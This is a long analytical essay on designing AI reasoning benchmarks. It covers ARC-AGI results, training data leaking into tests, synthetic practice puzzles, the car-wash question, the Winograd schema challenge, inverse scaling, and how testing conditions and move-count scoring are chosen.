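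In one task, the solver has to pick out the colour in the middle of a row, and a person described the rule that way. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, put their code numbers in order and take the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, even though the numbers are only labels for colours.

OpenAI's o3 got 76% of grids right on the first try, slightly more than people's 73%. But about 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The models' rules also referred more often than people's to cells, rows and numbers, and less often to objects and shapes.

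I'd treat the 7% with caution. About 19% of people's right answers couldn't be classified because the rules were missing or unclear. If all of those answers relied on unintended rules, the figure for people would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. That's very unlikely, but the true gap could be a good deal smaller than 20 percentage points. People also saw coloured pictures while the models got digits, so people couldn't use the order of the digits as a shortcut.

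Grading only the grids can also underestimate how many of the intended rules a model has found. When o3 got the tasks as pictures, it stated the intended rule for 40% of them but produced only 29% of the grids correctly.

### Reading the logs of a game

A long game leaves much more evidence than a single answer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs from the spring of 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The foundation's staff wrote out a winning strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. They describe three common errors:

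- The model notices what a move does but doesn't work out what it is for. In one game, Opus knew by its fourth move that a key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another key poured or dipped paint. It never realised that it had to point the container the right way and then dip it to copy a picture.
- The model mistakes the game for one it knows. GPT-5.5 decided that ls20, which is about changing a symbol until it matches another, might be the arcade game Breakout. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* comments that a person who knew Breakout would almost never do this.
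- The model wins a level without understanding why. Opus finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 moves, believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push shapes into place, and it kept clicking on the targets and got nowhere.

The ka59 case matters most here because the right answer came from wrong reasoning. A test with only one level would have counted it as a success, but the later levels exposed the mistake. This is a good argument for building games with several levels. A designer could also ask the player after each level what each control does.

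The analysis gives examples and identifies the most common error, but it doesn't include how often each error occurred or a comparison with people. The Decoder's remark about Breakout is plausible but untested. Liu, Warrier and colleagues have recordings of people thinking aloud as they played the same games, so someone could check how often people also make false comparisons. The best models now complete almost all of these games, so the three errors no longer show what those models can't do.

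### How far to trust written reasoning

All of this assumes that the rule a model writes is related to how it got its answer. Beger and colleagues found some evidence for this, since the grid a model produced matched its stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, including cases where both were wrong. But a model could also find an answer some other way and then write a rule to fit it, and the two would still match.

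The reasoning may come from a different run than the one that was scored. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in ARC Prize's normal test, so the foundation ran it again in a mode that prompted it to describe its thinking. Those descriptions may be accurate, but asking a model to explain itself can change how it plays.

A model's stated rule can also change from one attempt to the next. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 test items three times, the models' rules fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. A single stated rule is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually solves that kind of puzzle.

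This affects a result from *PotARCin*, in which models that had written a correct program for a rule often gave answers elsewhere that contradicted it. When those other answers were wrong, they agreed with the program only 21% of the time, but a low figure was to be expected because a wrong answer will nearly always contradict a correct program. The models also answered each question in a separate conversation, so they may have found the right rule in one and missed it in another. The result is good evidence that the models were unreliable, but it doesn't show that they ignored a rule they had in mind.

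Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its words. Mondorf and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B represents tasks similarly when they involve the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, even if the grids look different. They caution that this is only a correlation, so the model may represent the operation without using that information to produce its answer.

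A more practical check is to use the stated rule to predict the model's answer to a new puzzle. For example, the tester can check Claude's rule for the middle colour with a new row of colours 3, 1, 8, 4 and 6, where the middle colour is 8. Each colour appears once, so Claude's rule puts them in order as 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8 and picks 3. If the model answers 3, it is very probably following its stated rule, because hardly any other method would produce that mistake. If it answers 8, it probably wasn't using that rule on this row. The tester should include the new row in the same conversation as the original puzzle, so that the model doesn't start again with a different rule, and should repeat the check with several rows.

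## Protecting the test from training aimed at it

A developer can train a model for a test without ever seeing a private item. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this for the older ARC grid puzzles:

1. A model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. It tries to solve them and writes out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the answers and discards the wrong ones.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to right answers.
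5. The improved model goes back to the first step.

Grid puzzles suit this loop because a program can check an answer cell by cell, so nobody has to read the reasoning and the loop can run through millions of puzzles. Eventually the model has practised on so many that most private items resemble at least one of them. The private set then no longer tests how well the model handles new puzzles.

Longer rules are harder to train for. Suppose every rule combines two operations from a library of 100, which gives 10,000 possible rules. A million practice puzzles would cover each rule about 100 times. If every rule combines four operations, there are 100 million possible rules, and the same million puzzles would cover at most 1% of them. A model that has mastered every pair of operations may still manage four in a row without having seen that combination, but it would then have learned something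 closer to what the test is meant to measure.

### Evidence from the grid puzzles

ARC Prize (2025) tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC puzzles, giving it the grids as digits with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and later referred to 6 as magenta, and these are the colours ARC uses for those digits. Two different colours picked at random from the ten would have a 1 in 90 chance of matching, so the model had very probably learned ARC's colour code in training.

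That is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but the puzzles have been public since 2019, so they could easily have been included unintentionally. Knowing that 3 means green also isn't enough to solve a puzzle. ARC Prize believes that training on similar puzzles has helped models on both grid versions of the test, but it couldn't tell whether developers did this deliberately. Chollet and colleagues add that they can't measure how much the training helped.

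NVARC is a clearer case because its developers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget of NVIDIA, published what they did. It won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest with a score of 24%, ahead of the runner-up's 17%. The team's published data include 103,000 synthetic puzzles and 3.2 million augmented ones, which are probably existing puzzles with changes such as rotated grids or swapped colours. They used these to train a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which is tiny by current standards.

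The contest's time limit was too short for long reasoning during the test. According to NVIDIA, the team therefore had larger models do the hard reasoning beforehand, while they were creating the practice puzzles. The small model then only had to "recognize and adapt patterns". It also trained during the test. Systems of this kind train briefly on each puzzle's own examples before answering it. Given three example pairs, such a system can hide one, practise producing it from the other two, and repeat this with rotated and recoloured copies.

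NVARC's result shows that a small model that has practised on enough similar puzzles can do fairly well on items that never leaked, at about $0.20 per task. It doesn't show how much the synthetic puzzles contributed, because the system also trained during the test and included a second kind of network. Another 2025 entry, CompressARC, gives a rough idea of what training during the test can do by itself, because it trains a new network on each puzzle and uses no practice puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved at least 20% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only 4% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks. CompressARC's network is also far smaller than NVARC's, so practice puzzles may not explain the whole gap between its 4% and NVARC's 24%.

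### What the defences cost

A fully private set gives the best protection against leaks, but it can't be used to test most of the models people want to know about. Companies such as OpenAI and Google run their models on their own servers, so testing one means sending the company the questions. ARC Prize therefore keeps two hidden sets of 120 tasks each for ARC-AGI-2. It uses the fully private set for its contest and tests commercial models on the "semi-private" set, which could leak from a company's servers.

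A hidden set can also become less reliable without leaking. If a developer tests many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score is luck. Suppose 20 versions each have an even chance of solving each of 120 tasks. They will average about 50%, but the best will typically score 58% or 59%. In the 2025 contest, teams submitted 15,154 entries and could see their semi-private scores as they went. Chollet and colleagues reported results on the private set only once, after the contest had closed, so nobody could use that set to choose between versions.

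A model that does worse on hidden items than on public ones may have trained on the public ones. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq, a company that builds software around other companies' models, saw many models do much worse on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks than on the public ones. The Decoder's explanation is that public tasks probably ended up in the training data. The hidden tasks might also be harder, which a designer can check by giving both sets to people. If people do equally well on both and the model doesn't, training on the public tasks is the more likely explanation.

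ARC-AGI-3 goes further by using hidden games that share few mechanics with the public ones, so practising on imitations of the public games should help less. It has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, half of them semi-private. ARC Prize uses the public games only as a demonstration. It released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying recorded human moves, and it doesn't include scores on the public games in its official leaderboard.

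The drawback is that outsiders can't judge the hidden games by playing the public ones. The defence also works only if developers don't guess what the hidden games are like. A developer who trains on thousands of varied games may cover many of the hidden games' mechanics without having seen any of those games. The near-perfect scores of late 2026 could therefore reflect a broad ability to learn games, very broad practice, or both.

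Using each item only once avoids leaks and repeated selection, but it is expensive. The 486 people who tested games for ARC-AGI-3 got about $130 each for attending. If each person came once, these payments totaled about $63,000 before bonuses, or nearly $470 for each of the 135 games in the final benchmark. A fresh set for every new model would cost that much again, and people would have to try each set to show that it was no harder than the last. A computer can produce some items almost for free, such as the tangles of lines described earlier, but a developer can produce them too.

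An easier option is to publish one item as a decoy and keep matched variants unpublished. If people find all the versions equally hard, a model that passes only the published one was probably trained on it or on discussions of it. However, the variants are only semi-private once the designer has sent them to a company's servers.

Developers could also disclose what they trained on. NVIDIA did this in 2026 with *Nemotron RL ARC AGI v1*, a set of 10,000 puzzles drawn at random from about 66,000. The set is for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, here 1 for an exactly correct grid and 0 for anything else. NVIDIA listed the puzzles' sources and said it had excluded the 514 distinct puzzles in the public evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

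Anyone testing a model trained on this set can at least account for its practice on ARC-style grids. But the description mentions excluding puzzles by ID, and a rotated copy under a new ID could get past that check. Developers also choose whether to disclose such training, and one with a flattering score has little reason to do so.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether he should walk or drive to the car wash, which was 50 metres away. All four told him to walk, although the car has to be there too. The post then drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). Any model trained on web text collected since then may have had the answer in its training data.

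Within days, Felix Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that provides access to them. He reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 models correctly said "drive" on a single try. Over ten tries each, five models always said it and 33 never did, and 106 of the 530 answers (20%) were right. He also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% said "drive". The task is therefore easy for people, though less so than he expected.

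The question is a poor test item, however, because guessing gets it right half the time and a model biased toward driving would always pass. Perplexity's Sonar Pro sometimes answered "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food to replace them causes pollution.

Variants of a question can reveal this. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card should walk, so a model that still says "drive" probably isn't thinking about why the car is needed. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 pairs of everyday questions. In each pair, one version has an unstated requirement, and a small edit removes it in the other. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry.

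The researchers recorded a digital fingerprint of every question before testing any models, so others could check that the questions hadn't changed. They then tested ten models as they stood in July 2026. The table compares their results with Wunderlich's.

| Question | Models tested | Right answers from models | Right answers from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original car-wash question | 53 | 20% | 71.5% |
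| Walk or drive across the street to get new tyres fitted | 10 | 46% | At least 80% |
| All questions where something has to be brought along | 10 | 73% | At least 80% |
| All 100 questions with an unstated requirement | 10 | 94% | 96.5% |
| The same 100 with the requirement removed | 10 | 78% | 90% |

The human scores in the last four rows are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which at least four of five people agreed. Even so, the models often missed the requirement in the questions most like the original, and they often applied a requirement that wasn't there. Claude Opus 4.6, which had answered the original correctly in all ten of Wunderlich's runs, got every question with a requirement right but chose the wrong action 18% of the time when there was none. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro told the two versions apart as well as people did.

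This is not quite a test of whether developers trained on the famous question. At least half of the ten models existed before the question spread, so they probably hadn't seen it in training. GPT-5.4, which came out later, chose the right action in only 47% of its answers to questions where something had to be brought along, which suggests its developers hadn't trained it much on this kind of question. All ten models are older than the best models of December 2026, so the results don't show how those would do.

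Small changes in how a tester asks the question can affect the answer as much as training does. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving for all six wordings of the car-wash question. But it favoured walking only slightly even when the destination was a coffee shop 10 metres away, so its car-wash answer mostly reflected a general bias toward driving. In Wunderlich's test, the same model answered "drive" only once in ten tries.

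*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a still larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the question right in 20 out of 20 tries when its instructions contained only a short reasoning template, but in 0 out of 20 when the same template was part of a long set of instructions. A chatbot may start to pass only because its developer changed its instructions, so a tester who wants to detect training has to keep the instructions the same.

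Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 trickier questions for *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, such as how to light a lighter 50 metres under water. The best of 12 models avoided the trap only 54.8% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often models fail ordinary questions, because the researchers kept questions that a strong model had failed and rewrote others to hide the trap better. In some cases, a model noticed the problem but complied anyway. When the researchers followed up on these cases by asking about the relevant fact without the misleading task, the model could often supply it. If models already have the knowledge, a modest amount of training might get them to use it, and a whole family of such questions could suddenly stop being informative.

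### When practice is fair

NVIDIA released its puzzles for researchers who want to improve abstract reasoning, which is a good reason to train a model on them. But comparing the trained model with people who have never practised is a problem. The people who tested ARC-AGI-3 games were seeing them for the first time, and ARC Prize wants its official scores to come from models in a similar position.

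NVARC trained on 103,000 synthetic puzzles, far more than any person practices on. Even at 30 seconds each, the average time people need for an ARC-AGI-1 task, a person would take about 860 hours to solve them all, or roughly five months of full-time work. A fair test would compare NVARC with someone who had spent those months on grid puzzles.

A separate issue is whether the gain carries over to tasks unlike those in training. If practising on grids also makes a model better at unfamiliar games, it has learned something general, and there is less reason to discount its score. Most of the available evidence is indirect:

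- Training a small Llama model on the Alice problem, as described earlier, hardly helped it with a related problem about two characters.
- The best models had improved greatly on ARC's grids by March 2026, yet they scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its release. Even allowing for the scoring and test settings, there was little sign that skill with grids carried over.
- ARC Prize had researchers write harnesses, meaning the software around a model during a test, for three of the public games. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but left it at 0% on bp35.

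ARC Prize concluded from the harness results that such gains don't carry over to unseen games, but its own example is mixed. The three games were ls20, ft09 and vc33, so tr87 was also new to the researchers, and their work helped there. Few people completed bp35, so it may be an unusually hard test of whether gains carry over.

NVIDIA's training set has a similar gap. The held-out puzzles used to check progress all come from ARC, so a better score on them would show that a model can solve new grids, but not that it reasons better about anything else.

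A direct test would train one copy of a model on ARC's grid puzzles and another copy for equally long on something unrelated. Both would then attempt new grid puzzles and newly invented games. Suppose the first copy goes from 20% to 80% on grids and from 30% to 33% on games, while the second stays at 20% on grids and reaches 32% on games. Then nearly all of the benefit is confined to grids, and the 80% is a poor guide to how the model reasons elsewhere. If the first copy instead reached 60% on games, the training would have taught it something much broader.

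Only the developer can run this experiment on a commercial model, but anyone with enough computing power could run it on an open model such as Qwen3, using the puzzles NVIDIA has released.

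## Choosing tasks that do not fall to larger models alone

A test can stop working even if nobody trains for it, because newer models improve at nearly everything. Several test designers have tried to find tasks that would resist this general improvement and explained in advance why they expected to succeed, so their reasons can be compared with the results.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schema test in 2011 to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He disliked how much the Turing test rewards evasion and trickery. Each question in his test asks what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it's too big, and "it" is the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like these,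 which differ by a word or two that changes what the pronoun refers to. It is named after Terry Winograd, who used such a pair in his 1972 thesis.

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern explain in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* how the pairs defeat simple tricks. The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random. A program that always chooses the thing mentioned first will get one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, so it should score 50%. The same is true of any trick that ignores the word that differs between the two sentences.

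A program could still use statistics about that word, so Levesque and colleagues ruled out two kinds of pair:

- In one rejected pair, some women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant, or because "they" were carcinogenic. Pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic, so the solver can ignore the rest of the sentence.
- In another, a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, or so slow. Both vehicles can go fast, but "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in print. Replacing the racecar with a delivery truck fixes this.

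They called the remaining questions "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large body of text would reliably answer them. To pass, a program had to come close to human accuracy. They thought such a program would most likely need explicit knowledge of space, time, emotions and social life, and procedures for reasoning about them.

The test looked very hard for years. It ran as a contest only once, in 2016, when the best of six programs got 58% on 60 preliminary pronoun questions. But *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that a language model scored 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences in May 2019, and that another scored 90.1% that November. People get about 95%.

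These models had learned from huge amounts of ordinary text, and their developers then trained them further on pronoun questions in the same style. Their success on the test therefore came from both general progress and targeted training.

The ban on word statistics failed because it targeted the methods of 2011, such as counting a phrase's search results. A language model picks up much subtler patterns from text, probably including many about which things fit inside others. Some pairs also broke the rules. Other researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved from simple associations, like the one between a roof and "repaired". But a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so they can't explain a score of 90%.

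Yanai Elazar and colleagues also blamed lax scoring and knowledge leaked from the training data. When they corrected for these problems, the models did significantly worse. The 90% therefore overstated the models' ability, though they were still far better than the programs of 2016.

Several people had predicted this. Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance. He and his co-authors, who include Levesque's two collaborators, now accept that solving the schemas doesn't show common sense.

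### The Inverse Scaling Prize

In 2022, Ian McKenzie and other researchers ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, which offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. On such a task, making models bigger would widen the gap with people. Eleven entries won prizes.

One winner, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose Ann has a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $50. She loses, but she was still right to take the bet because it was worth $85 on average. Before the question, the model sees some worked examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. It could therefore wrongly learn that a bet was right if it paid off.

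Jason Wei and colleagues soon repeated the tests on models trained with up to five times as much computing power. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), they reported that scores still fell steadily as models grew on only four of the 11 tasks. On six others, scores fell up to a certain model size and then rose again. On the last, larger models did better.

Their explanation is that each task contains an easier task that competes with the real one. With Ann's bet, the easier task is to check whether she won. A small model can't do either task, so it gets about half the questions right by chance. A medium-sized model can do only the easier task, so it scores below half. A large model can work out the value of the bet and ignore the result. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 got every Hindsight Neglect question right.

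If that explanation is correct, a falling score may mean that models are partway to solving the task. A designer who sees newer models doing worse should check whether their wrong answers all follow the same plausible but wrong rule. If they do, the models have probably learned enough to apply that rule by mistake, and later models may learn to avoid it.

### The ARC scores

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for much longer as models grew. ARC Prize estimates that base language models, which answer without first reasoning at length, grew 50,000-fold in scale while making little progress on the test. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024.

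The table gives the main results for all three versions, and its last column shows the type of task set. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) notes that from 2024 onwards the first version had 100 semi-private and 100 private tasks.

| Date | Version | System | Score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | Winner of the first contest | About 20% | Private |
| Before the 2024 contest | 1 | Best contest system | 33% | Private |
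| Late 2024 | 1 | Best entry in the 2024 contest | 55.5% | Private |
| December 2024 | 1 | OpenAI's o3, with very high compute | 87.5% | Semi-private |
| April 2025 | 2 | OpenAI's o3 | About 3% | Semi-private |
| November 2025 | 2 | NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | 24% | Private |
| December 2025 | 2 | Poetiq's software | 54% | Semi-private |
| December 2025 | 2 | Poetiq's software with GPT-5.2 | 75% | Public |
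| Early 2026 | 2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | Semi-private |
| December 2026 | 2 | Fields Model, winner of the 2026 contest | 91.25% | Private |
| March 2026 | 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Semi-private |
| July 2026 | 3 | Best model at the time | 7.8% | Semi-private |
| September 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% in another test setup | Semi-private |
| December 2026 | 3 | Tufa Labs, winner of the 2026 contest | 72.56% | Private |

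Poetiq's two scores from December 2025 show why the last column matters. Someone who saw only the 75% might have thought ARC-AGI-2 was nearly beaten, but the best hidden-set score listed for that month was 54%. The two runs used different models, so not all of the gap comes from the choice of tasks. The 54% and the 84.6% come from IntuitionLabs, a company that compiles such results.

The results of the 2026 contest come from Faisal, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score. Fields Model is Yi-Chia Chen's entry. Entrants can't use the internet during scoring, so they can't call a commercial model such as GPT or Claude. ARC Prize's contest rules also require them to publish their code before they learn their private scores.

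### How long each version lasted

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85%, which is a convenient score for comparing all three versions. The next table shows how many months after each version's release a system first scored roughly 85% on hidden tasks.

| Version | Released | Time until a commercial model reached about 85% | Time until an offline contest entry did |
|---|---|---|---|
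| 1 | November 2019 | 61 months | Not reached by the end of the 2024 contest |
| 2 | March 2025 | About 11 months | 20 months |
| 3 | March 2026 | 5 months | Not reached after 8 months |

The five-month figure for ARC-AGI-3 depends on the more favourable test setup. In the standard setup, the best score in December was 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2, so by that measure the games have lasted at least eight months.

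Reasoning models didn't exist for most of ARC-AGI-1's five years. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and ARC Prize announced o3's high score that December. ARC-AGI-1 therefore lasted about three months against reasoning models, less than either of its successors. Its longer overall life mainly shows that it resisted larger base models very well, so it isn't good evidence that each new version is weaker than the last.

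Models similarly did poorly on the Winograd challenge for about eight years, then it stopped being hard for them within a few months. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% to at least 62.7% between July and September 2026. A long run of low scores is therefore weak evidence that a test will stay hard, because scores can rise very quickly once one model starts to do well.

### Why the scores rose

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 has come more from new methods than from larger models. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the latest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, long after reasoning models had largely solved it. In the 2024 contest, small offline systems improved by training briefly on each puzzle's examples. ARC Prize (2024) reported similar progress on a separate leaderboard that allowed large commercial models and 1,000 times as much computing power.

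Extra computing power did help o3 once it had the new method. Its score rose from 75.7% to 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. But OpenAI had also trained the tested model on most of the public training tasks, so that training, rather than the method or the compute, may explain part of its score.

ARC-AGI-2 gives a cleaner check on compute because its contest limits how much a program can use while it runs. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) gives the limit as 12 hours on four L4 graphics cards, which are modest by data-centre standards. On that hardware, the open model Qwen3.8-27B can write about 21 million tokens, or 62,000 per required grid, which is enough for one long attempt at each grid but not two.

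The best private score under these limits rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Using more compute while answering can't explain much of that rise, so contestants must have had better models or used them better.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a leading entry that did both. It scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, which uses semi-private tasks despite its name. The system runs an open model with 176 billion parameters, 44 times as many as NVARC's, with some parts removed and others stored at very low precision. Several copies of the model independently write and test programs for a puzzle, and then another step checks their work and revises the answers. Frieder credits the result to many choices working together rather than to any single one.

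However, a model didn't need to be large to get a respectable score. Faisal mentions a model trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters that scored 35.69% on the same leaderboard. It beat NVARC's winning score from the year before with about a fiftieth as many parameters, so someone had found a much better method, better practice puzzles, or both.

Attention is harder to separate from the other causes. By the end of 2024, ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had changed their priorities to work on the test, and several large companies had told it about internal projects. The number of teams in its contests rose from 1,455 in 2025 to 8,466 in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers two contests. More people bring more new ideas, but also more practice puzzles and more chances for a lucky entry.

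Results on the ARC-AGI-3 games offer some evidence that general progress mattered more than work on the test itself. In ARC Prize's report on the contest's first milestone in summer 2026, Tufa Labs said its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see the game as images. Hand-built tools made its system worse. Tufa had built StochasticGoose, the small network that led the preview contest, but its new entry used a general-purpose Qwen model that wrote its own code.

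That is one team's account, and Frieder's entry for the games is a partial counterexample. It didn't train on the test games, but one version used a model trained on recordings of the system's own attempts at tasks. The best explanation for the high scores on ARC-AGI-1 is the arrival of reasoning models. On the later versions, better general models probably account for most of the improvement, but how much came from practice on similar tasks is unknown.

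### Novelty, interaction and efficiency

Among the design choices that slowed models down, novelty seems to have the best record. It kept base models from solving ARC-AGI-1 by recall, even as they grew enormously, but it stopped working once models could try an idea, see it fail and try another. Novelty no longer protects a test for years, but it is still worth having, because without it ordinary growth in training data may be enough for models to pass.

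Making rules interact, as ARC-AGI-2 did, held off AI systems for less time. At launch, ARC Prize predicted that passing would require new methods for adapting during the test, or new kinds of system, rather than just steadily more compute. The contest results fit this prediction fairly well. But ARC Prize had predicted what passing would require, not how long it would take, and new methods arrived within a year.

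Interaction makes a task harder in a different way, because a player has to decide what to find out, remember it and act on it dozens of moves later. Models that excelled at grid puzzles scored almost nothing on the games at first, so interaction tested something the puzzles didn't. However, GPT-6 Astra's two scores show that part of the difficulty came from limits on how much of its earlier reasoning a model could keep. Better software can remove those limits without any change to the model, so a designer shouldn't count on that difficulty to last.

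Counting moves was meant to be the strongest defence, because ARC Prize expected that even an AI that could finish a game would need many more moves than a person. ARC Prize now says this holds for brute-force programs but not for the best models, which either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people. In the more favourable setup, one run of Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level than the median player.

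Counting moves therefore works well against blind search but doesn't stop a model that has understood the rules from scoring well. It also makes progress harder to see. Under ARC-AGI-3's squared scoring, a model that finished every level with five times as many moves as the reference player would score only 4%. Designers who use such a score should also publish the share of levels completed, so readers can tell a model that finishes levels inefficiently from one that fails them.

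Cost may distinguish people from machines for a little longer. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players less than $20. But on ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 was cheaper than people by late 2025. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that it cost $1.90 per task, less than the bonus people got for solving one. Cost also depends on what companies charge, which has little to do with reasoning.

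### Whether designers can keep up

In an Epoch AI podcast episode on whether AI benchmarks are doomed, the host presented the pessimistic case that most new benchmarks last only months, good ones last a year or two, and some now cost millions of dollars. The host added that models may improve so quickly that a test is out of date before its designers finish it.

ARC-AGI-3 fits that description. Developing it took at least eight months, from the preview games to the full release, and a model came close to the maximum score five months later.

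Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, is more optimistic. He points to GPQA, a set of very hard science questions from late 2023 that lasted about two years, even after reasoning models arrived. He thinks designers should work faster and in smaller pieces, releasing a few sample tasks early and changing direction if models solve them. In his view, there is a new benchmark to be made whenever someone can spend half a day trying and failing to get an AI to do a useful task.

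His colleague Tom Adamczewski prefers tasks whose difficulty can be increased almost without limit. He works on MirrorCode, in which an AI has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but whose code it can't read. The programs range from tiny utilities to ones with about 100,000 lines of code, and much larger ones would be possible. Even so, models had solved many of the early tasks before release, which surprised him.

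Both examples are hard for people. GPQA requires expert knowledge, and Adamczewski guesses that one MirrorCode program would take an experienced engineer several weeks. A designer of easy tasks can't keep making them harder, because eventually most people will fail too. ARC has already moved a long way in that direction. People take about ten times as long on a puzzle in the second version as in the first, and they failed more than half of their attempts at the public games in the third.

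Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release the next version, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027 and wants it to test whether AI can invent new ideas. If most untrained adults can't do its tasks, it may be an excellent test of invention but not of ordinary reasoning.

So the pessimists are probably right about any fixed set of short, self-contained puzzles meant to last for years. The optimists' case is stronger for small, disposable tests. A designer could write 20 tasks of a new type in a week, try them on a few people and the best models, and drop the type if the models pass. This won't work if designers run out of task types that people find easy and models don't, and nobody has measured how fast that is happening.

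Burnham also argues that a benchmark is useful even if models pass it the day it comes out, because the result still reduces uncertainty about what they can do. This is especially true of easy tasks. If a model passes a new type of puzzle before anyone outside the design team has seen it, the developer can't have trained on that test, so the pass is better evidence than the same score a year later.

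## Setting the conditions for the AI's attempt

A model's score on the same easy tasks can depend heavily on how the tester runs it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one setup and 99.9% in another. To compare a model with people, a designer has to decide what the model may remember, use and spend, and check each choice against what the people had. The table makes this comparison for ARC Prize's official test as it stood in mid-2026.

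| Condition | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Short prompt and a list of actions | The same |
| Display | Coloured screen | Text version of the grid |
| Memory | Whatever they remembered | Recent moves and the model's own notes, but not its earlier reasoning |
| Tools | None | None supplied |
| Limit on each game | About 20 minutes, 30 at most | Five times the median player's moves on each level |
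| Preparation | None for these games | No harness built for the test |

### Prompts, memory, tools and spending

The prompt should tell the model exactly as much as people were told. The prompt in *ARC-AGI-3* begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and then explains how to reply. Adding "explore before you plan" would give away part of the strategy that the games test. Even neutral wording can suit some models better than others. ARC Prize changed its prompt after noticing that GPT and Gemini responded to the original differently from other models, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

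Memory matters most in a long game. People carry a plan from one move to the next without help, but a language model starts each move with only the text the harness sends it. Whoever writes the harness therefore decides what the model remembers.

The people who tested the games had no tools. A model that can write and run programs could build its own copy of a game and try thousands of moves in it before making a real one. ARC Prize supplies no tools, but it can't see whether a company's system uses tools on the company's own servers.

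People had one attempt at each game, but a model effectively gets extra attempts if the tester runs it at several settings and publishes the best result.

A full run of the best models can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so most testers need a spending limit. Lower reasoning effort can cost more. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra cost $26,098 at maximum reasoning effort and $48,090 at medium effort, where it also scored much worse. At maximum effort it needed fewer moves, and each move required another paid request to the model. A $30,000 limit would have stopped the medium-effort run before it finished, but not the maximum-effort run.

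The last choice is whether to allow a harness built specifically for the test. ARC Prize excludes harnesses whose designers had seen the test games, and also harnesses designed for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. The nearest equivalent for people would be a coach who tells them, just before the test, what usually works.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores moves

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula for each level that the AI completes:

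$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{median person's moves}}{\text{AI's moves}}\right)^2$$

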